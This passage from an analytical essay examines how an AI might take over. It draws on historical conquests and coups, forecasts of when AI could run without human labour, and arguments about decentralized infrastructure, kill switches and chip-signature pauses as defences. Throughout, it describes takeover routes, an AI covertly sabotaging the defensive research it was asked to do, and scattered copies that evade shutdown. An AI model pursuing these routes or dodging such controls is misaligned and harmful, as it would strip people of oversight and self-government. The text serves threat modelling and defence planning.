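This reason for restraint has limits. An AI could overestimate how well it would manage alone, or have a goal that doesn't require it to survive, such as finishing one task whatever the consequences. It would also need only some people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical work. Spain kept control of a population much larger than its own for centuries while depending on its labor.

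The AI's dependence on workers would also give them some power over it, as Manco had over Pizarro when he stopped cooperating. But Manco could call on people who already obeyed him, whereas technicians at power stations and chip factories in many countries would have to organize themselves while an AI might be reading their messages.

### How far off self-sufficiency is

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee explain why their estimates differ so much.

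Lee's main evidence is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the conversation, he reported on Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. Cotra thinks the "brains" of robots are the bigger problem, which rapid progress in AI could solve. Binder agrees, noting that people have long done skilled work by remote control with fairly simple machines, so better control should make existing hardware much more useful.

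The numbers alone don't settle whether an AI would need to capture anything. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of human workers, and says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 useful ones this year and doubled production annually, they would have made ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. If each robot lasted only a week instead of a year, keeping the same number at work would require 52 times the production, or about six more years of doubling.

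This arithmetic favours Cotra only if employers would buy the robots. Few would pay for machines that wear out in a week, so production might never begin to double. Cotra says that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and the number of useful ones may not have started to grow.

Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error. Both answers are plausible, but trial and error would take time, and the power would have to stay on while the AI experimented.

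Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while a person does the rest. Binder says such gaps would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twenty-fold before it needed more workers. But the larger economy would still depend on people. It would stop if they all died, and it might stop if they all refused to work.

An AI could reach a weaker form of independence much earlier, by directing people instead of replacing them. Lee thinks a model could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people wouldn't accept this, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the work is spread over mines, forests and telephone poles around the world. Cotra worries more about when an AI needs only thousands or hundreds,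 because it might then find enough people by threat or persuasion. She wants researchers to count how many people the AI industry needs now and track how the number falls. Without such a count, the forecasts rest mostly on judgment about how quickly robots will improve.

Even a fully automated industry would not make every AI self-sufficient. The owners would control the machines at first, so an AI would still need to take control from them or have someone put it in charge.

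### Captured empires, settlers and coups

Spain needed the people it conquered, but nineteenth-century settlers often wanted only land. By 1827 the Cherokee of the south-eastern United States had a written constitution, an elected chief, a supreme court and a capital at New Echota. In 1835 American officials signed a treaty with a small faction that had no authority to give up the Cherokee homeland. The principal chief, John Ross, protested, but the US Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers forced most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died. The United States wanted a signature to make the removal look legal, but it did not want Cherokee officials to govern or collect taxes for it.

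The native peoples of California lived in hundreds of small communities with no common ruler, and they fared no better. Their population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, as settlers killed many of them and others died of disease and hunger. Some were forced to work, so the settlers had some use for native labour. But neither having a central government nor lacking one protected people from settlers who kept arriving and could feed and arm themselves.

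The English settlers at Jamestown, in Virginia, relied on corn from the neighbouring Powhatan people in their first years after 1607. As the colony grew, the settlers needed less of the Powhatans' corn and more of their land. An AI that became self-sufficient might change in a similar way, so its good behaviour while it depended on people may be a poor guide to how it would behave later.

A coup resembles what an AI inside a government might do. In *Coup d'État* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak described plotters who infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. He thought a coup needed a state with a political centre worth seizing.

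Holding the centre of government isn't always enough to take over a country. On 23 February 1981 armed civil guards seized Spain's parliament with the cabinet and 350 deputies inside. Senior officials who were not in the building formed a temporary government, and King Juan Carlos telephoned army commanders and appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup. The plotters had captured nearly every elected leader in the country, but the army could still take orders from the king, and the plotters gave up the next day.

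The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. Coups led by top commanders succeed more often than those from the lower ranks because commanders can more easily convince others that the outcome is settled. Kokotajlo described the conquistadors similarly. An AI that advised both sides could influence what every officer expected the others to do.

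Automated forces would make a coup easier still. Some of the soldiers in Madrid had to decide whom to believe, but a drone would follow any order that its software accepted as valid. Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency, when every country relies wholly on an automated military, and thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to. People could take over this way first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. Binder thinks automation would remove some of the protection citizens now have, because a ruler who needs neither their taxes nor their service can ignore them, as many rulers with oil money already do.

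### Where centralization matters

Centralization matters most to an AI that wants existing institutions to work for it. The table compares the routes.

| Route to control | Closest historical case | How much centralization matters |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a state or its infrastructure, by capture or from inside | Spain in Peru, or a successful coup | Much. One office or control system can bring many others with it. |
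| Gradual disempowerment | None is close. Rulers who live on oil money share one feature of it. | Little at first, because thousands of separate employers and officials can each hand over their own decisions. |
| An industrial base of its own | Settlers who no longer need their neighbours | Little, and early on it may hinder the AI, because people could cut off concentrated computing. |
| Destroying humanity | None | Hardly at all for extinction. Shared systems could make a disaster spread faster. |

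Gradual disempowerment could still end in centralization. Growiec and Prettner expect a "strong force" toward it because AI programs, unlike skilled people, are easy to copy. Small differences between rival AIs could then grow until one dominated the others. They assume that energy and hardware don't run short, and a shortage of either would slow this down. If they are right, a world that started with many independent companies and states might not keep many independent decision-makers. Reliance on a few suppliers of AI models would speed up centralization.

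The routes can also follow one another. An AI could gain influence as people delegated work to it, use that influence to command a state, and have the state build the robots that made it self-sufficient. Centralization would matter most in the middle stage, and the length of that stage depends on how long AI needs people. An AI would have to work through human institutions for about half a century by Lee's median estimate, but might need them for less than ten years by Cotra's.

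## Decentralizing infrastructure as a defence, and what it would give up

If an AI would have to work through human grids, payment networks and governments for some years, people could try to make those systems harder to take over by giving them fewer central points of control. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for this since 2023. The main difficulty is that people would also use power stations, networks and data centres to stop an AI.

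### Buterin's case for dispersal

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Rulers of large empires could not watch every place and had to delegate, so some people always kept some freedom. Distance helped the Itza Maya keep theirs. Modern transport weakened this protection, and Buterin expects AI to remove the limit on how much a ruler can watch. He fears that if software lets a company with 500 employees serve over a hundred million customers, it could also let 500 politicians, or a board of five, control a whole country.

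Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, proposes "d/acc", or "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Engineers would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and would prefer those that spread power rather than concentrate it. A Chinese translation of the same essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), compares the aim to democratic Switzerland or to Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many peoples long stayed outside any state. Buterin contrasts both with feudal lords in their castles.

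He applied the idea to AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and in one of its two endings a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fill buildings with sensors and air filters. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose and its attack would have a high chance of partly failing.

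His example is airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would lead to at most one new case on average. The figures are rough, but they help explain why he likes passive defences such as air filters, which would keep working even if somebody captured the health ministry.

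Buterin names three conditions for defences like these to protect more than a few enthusiasts. Local bodies must run physical security, and they must not all answer to the same AI. An AI attempting a takeover must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It must also not control what people read so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on whether governments buy everything from one contractor or build some of it locally. He wants defenders to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into finding every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"), because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack.

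### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, but doubted that the defences would exist in time. In his scenario, political and business leaders trust the misaligned AI, and its developer may have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business. Another reader, Abram Demski, added that AI would also have to invent the defensive technology, and that if all the best AIs were allied, they could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

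Tom Davidson thought people might notice the sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and investigate if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect only the few that mattered. Some employees would be suspicious, he said, but they could not convince enough of the others.

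The two also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo fears that an AI six months ahead would beat defenders who had a trustworthy but weaker one. Davidson thinks six months matters little because any large physical project takes years. If he is right, filters and local power stations would also take years, so people would have to start on them before they were sure they needed them.

Demski's objection is strongest against inventions that don't exist yet, such as the wearable device Buterin imagines, which would print medicines in response to an infection. It is much weaker against generators, banknotes and manual switches, which people already know how to make without advanced AI. These older measures protect less, but they can be ready before anyone has to trust an AI to design defences.

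### What the ordinary measures protect

Islanding, or running part of a power grid on its own, protects essential services from the loss of the national grid. Suppose a town needs 20 megawatts (MW) in winter and has a 5 MW gas engine. If its hospital, water pumps and heating plant need 4 MW, the engine can keep them running, as long as engineers can disconnect everyone else. Local generation is not enough, because most rooftop solar panels switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews, and an island needs equipment that can keep its frequency and voltage stable.

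Being able to run equipment by hand protects against an intruder in the control system, as it did in Ukraine in 2015, but only as long as the staff remember how to do it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. Manual work is slow, which gives people time to correct mistakes.

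Jackson, who wrote his essay for the RAND Corporation, also gives a reason to invest in resilience that is unrelated to takeover. He expects accidents involving AI to be common, so a country that handles them well might overtake one that adopted advanced AI sooner. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains $80 billion a year and loses $20 billion. The first nets $40 billion a year and the second $60 billion, so the second country's total net gains catch up six years after the first country started.

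Offline payments let people buy food when the network is down. Normally a shop's terminal checks with the customer's bank that the account holds enough money. An offline terminal stores the payment and sends it later, so a dishonest customer could spend the same balance in several shops before their terminals reconnect. Banks therefore limit the amounts, and somebody has to bear the losses. In Sweden, where few people still pay in cash, the central bank agreed with banks and card companies in 2025 to make offline card payments possible for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by July 2026.

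Buying from several suppliers protects against a common-mode failure, such as the one behind the Polish attack. Ukrainian units use thousands of Starlink satellite terminals spread along the front, but all of them depend on one American company. In July 2025 a fault in the company's network cut their connections for about two and a half hours.

The most thorough measure is to take certain functions out of digital reach, as Steffenson proposes. For example, a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure protects a boiler whatever the control system orders. Owners have little incentive to pay for this. Connecting equipment to a network saves them money immediately, while Steffenson admits that the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until they need it. He thinks redesigning equipment once is becoming competitive with paying for ever more monitoring, but he gives no costs.

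All of these measures fit Chin and colleagues' account of control, in which people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI. A town that can pump its own water still controls its water supply, whatever happens to the national grid. But it would soon lose that control if an AI that had taken over the country tried to seize the pumps.

### Ukraine's small power stations

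Russia's bombing has given Ukraine a reason to disperse its electricity supply that no other large country has had. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, when peak demand the previous winter had been 18 GW. He planned to build up to 1 GW of small gas-fired plants that year and another 4 GW in the following years. Hospitals and water companies installed their own units, and households and shops bought hundreds of thousands of generators.

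Small plants are hard to destroy by bombing because each strike removes very little capacity. They also meet only a small part of Ukraine's electricity needs. Zelensky's full plan would cover about 28 percent of an 18 GW peak demand. Ukraine's solar industry association estimated that the country added at least 800 MW of solar panels in 2024, but at typical output for the region, these would average only about 100 MW over the year, and they produce nothing on winter evenings.

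Storage could fill part of that gap. In 2025 the energy company DTEK opened batteries at six sites with a combined output of 200 MW, for about €125 million. Together they store 400 MWh, enough to run for two hours at full power. A city that needed 100 MW through a ten-hour night would need two and a half times as much storage, which would cost about €310 million at the same price, and would still have to recharge it the next day.

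Diesel generators are cheap to buy but expensive to run. A small one burns roughly a third of a litre per kilowatt-hour, which cost about 18 hryvnias at the 2024 price of about 55 hryvnias a litre. That was about four times what households paid for grid electricity, although the government kept the household price below cost.

Ukraine still relied mainly on central institutions for its electricity. Three nuclear plants produce more than half of the country's supply. The national operator, Ukrenergo, imported up to about 2 GW from the European Union, built concrete shelters around important transformers, and published outage timetables so that neighbourhoods took turns losing power. Without an operator to share out the shortage, people near a working plant would have had power all day while others had none.

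Dispersed plants can also depend on a shared fuel. In October 2025 Russia struck Ukraine's gas production on a large scale, which threatened the fuel supply for small gas engines across the country. Heating was more exposed than electricity in some cities because large plants warm whole districts through pipes. After strikes on Kyiv in January 2026, thousands of apartment blocks had no heat in severe frost.

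Ukraine's experience is good evidence that small plants keep essential services going under bombardment, and that they supplement a national grid without replacing it. It is weaker evidence about an attack by an AI. Having many plants helps a great deal against missiles, which have to reach each one separately, but software that exploited one make of controller could reach every plant using it at once.

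### Infrastructure as an off-switch

Gruetzemacher's plan for containing an AI targets the infrastructure it needs to survive. He lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies, roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people. His mildest response affects at most one data centre. The next shuts down groups of data centres, cuts parts of the network and recalls robots. The last resort is to shut down power and production, which he expects would harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

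He wants people to prepare the switches beforehand. Every large power station would have a physical shutdown that nobody could bypass by hacking, and restarting the station would take two people on site. Robots would stop working unless humans regularly renewed a coded authorization, which the hardware would check. If somebody tampered with one of his automatic circuit breakers, it would disconnect the system.

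These plans work only if the authorities can find the machines, and the milder responses would miss any copies on consumer devices. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND weighed three ways governments could still respond to an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a huge area. By Gruetzemacher's account, Vermeer considered a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult and was unsure that the specialized AI would work. The electromagnetic pulse would also wreck equipment that people need to stay alive.

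A scattered AI would be harder to shut down, just as scattered peoples were harder for Spain to conquer, because each group or site has to be dealt with separately. If each site running a dangerous model had an independent 95 percent chance of shutting it down in time, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 86 percent with three sites, 36 percent with 20, and less than 1 percent with 100. Defenders don't always need every site to succeed, since a few surviving copies might have too little computing power to do much, but a surviving copy could spread again later.

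### Training without a centre

Developers have usually trained large AI models in a few enormous data centres, which governments can find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this could change. In the first, distributed training, one company splits the work among several distant data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, and a growing shortage of power at single sites gives other companies a reason to follow. Governments would have more sites to watch, but one company would still control all of them.

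Decentralized training has no such company. Volunteers or small firms contribute computers, each computer trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies periodically combine what they have learned. Slow connections between machines used to be the obstacle. New methods need as little as one five-hundredth of the communication, so ordinary internet lines may be fast enough. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each trained models with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on machines on different continents. Prime Intellect's copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

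These models performed worse than others of their size, and in mid-2025 no such network was fully free of central control. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful method themselves and can afford better chips. Decentralized networks could still be large. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to medical research, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. At a typical 400 watts each, they would draw 112 MW, and Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 MW. This comparison overstates what volunteers could train, since training a model requires much more communication between computers than Folding@home's work.

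Kryś and colleagues worry most about what they call shutdownability. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published it, but running many copies still takes specialized machines, mostly in large data centres that a government can approach. If a peer-to-peer network that members could freely join and leave were able to both train and run advanced models, no company would be responsible for it and nobody could turn it off. Work on running models this way had already begun. They report that people who build these networks recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

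### Slower warnings and repairs

Dispersed defenders can also be slow. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Andrew Faulhaber argues that nobody in the US government has clear authority to direct the response to a major attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the other agencies but cannot order them to act. Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure and seldom have to cooperate.

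Warnings reach these companies unevenly. Some groups that share warnings now charge fees after losing public funding, and the fees deter small firms. Anthropic offered over 150 companies and the US government access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not publish most of the flaws the model found. Publishing them before anyone had fixed them would have helped attackers, so the secrecy was sensible, but owners outside the group had to wait. The United States has more than 7,000 power plants. If the owners of 95 percent of them installed an urgent fix within a week, more than 350 plants would still be exposed.

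A central supplier can repair every customer's software in an hour, but a faulty update can break it just as fast, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates to a few machines before the rest. This keeps most of the speed of central repair and makes it possible to catch a bad update early.

Faulhaber would give CISA or another agency more authority and create an operations centre where officials from different agencies and levels of government meet in person, because an attack might cut their digital communications. Meeting in person also makes it harder for an AI to imitate a colleague.

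### Four systems compared

Redundancy can provide many of the benefits of dispersal more cheaply. It means having spare parts, sites or people that take over when the first ones fail, and a central authority can add it without giving up control. The table compares dispersal and redundancy for four systems.

| System | What dispersal gains | What it costs | Whether redundancy under central direction would do as well |
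|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Hospitals and water pumps keep working when the national grid fails. | Electricity is dearer, there is more equipment to secure, and sharing a shortage is harder. | Mostly, against accidents and bombing. It fails if an attacker commands the control room. |
| Payments | People can buy essentials without the network, or after a wrongful freeze of their accounts. | Fraud rises, and officials find it harder to cut off an AI that buys what it needs. | Mostly, against a breakdown. It gives no protection if someone misuses the hub. |
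| Command | Local commanders can act when leaders are dead, captured or deceived. | Some may attack without permission or break a truce. | Partly. Successors can replace a lost leader, but one false picture could mislead them all. |
| AI computing | No single company or government controls the most capable systems. | Nobody can reliably turn a dangerous model off. | Yes, for keeping services running, since one company can use several sites. It does nothing about the concentration of power. |

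During the blackouts of late 2022, the National Bank of Ukraine organized a network of more than a thousand bank branches with generators and backup communications. They stay open through outages, and customers of one bank can withdraw cash at another. The branches could hardly have agreed on this without central direction.

Backup systems can take over when the centre breaks down, but they help much less when an attacker controls the centre, because they then obey the attacker's orders too. As a defence against takeover, the case for dispersing control rather than just adding backups is therefore strongest where an attacker could gain command, as in payments and the armed forces, and weaker where an attacker could mainly cause a breakdown.

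### Dispersing services and concentrating AI

One way to combine these findings is to decentralize the infrastructure people depend on while keeping AI's infrastructure concentrated. Towns would have some power, water, cash and food that did not depend on national systems, and the most advanced chips would stay in a few known data centres. Shutting down those data centres would then do less harm, so the threat to do it would be more credible. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their findings.

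People and data centres use the same grid, but a very large data centre often has its own high-voltage connection, so grid operators can disconnect it without blacking out the neighbourhood. They would have to plan for how the sudden loss of demand would affect the rest of the grid. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own backup supply within moments of a fault on a power line. The loss of 1,500 MW of demand raised the voltage, and operators had to bring it back down.

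The Virginia data centres also kept computing. Most large sites have generators, and some run partly on their own gas turbines, as Elon Musk's xAI did at its first site in Memphis. Islanding therefore protects an AI just as it protects a hospital. Cutting grid power to shut down an AI would black out the neighbours before it stopped the data centre, so people would need a switch inside each site and staff willing to use it.

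The services are harder to separate from AI. Turning off a model that water companies, hospitals and food distributors all used would harm people even if every town had its own generators. Decentralization would therefore also require these services to be able to run without AI for some weeks, with staff who had practised doing so.

Buterin objects to concentrated AI because it puts great power in few human hands. He also thinks a single dominant AI is risky even if its owners mean well, because nobody would be left to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap models under collective ownership could keep individuals and countries from losing influence to a few providers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing authority over AI among citizens, states and companies, on the model of a federal constitution, and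 treating AI systems as another holder of power that needs checks.

Several parties can share control over computing power even if it is concentrated at a few sites. Buterin has proposed a "soft pause" that, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Under his proposal, the most powerful chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be valid for all such chips or none, so the bodies could not favour a friend or switch off only a rival.

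Any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so a stop would be likely in a real emergency, but mistaken stops would also be fairly common. If each body refused in 90 percent of real emergencies, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refused would be 99.9 percent. If each also refused by mistake in 1 percent of weeks, the chips would stop without good reason in about 3 percent of weeks, or once or twice a year. The 99.9 percent figure would not hold if all three bodies took advice from the same model, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

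The plan would also need a treaty, new chips and some way to deal with the old ones. Kokotajlo prefers international regulation too, and compares the authority he has in mind to the UN Security Council. One reader, Noah Weinberger, replied that the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto anything that threatens them. Buterin expects the strongest resistance from armed forces, which would want an exemption. He considers military-linked groups the main source of risk, and warns that the danger might increase if they alone could keep developing advanced AI.
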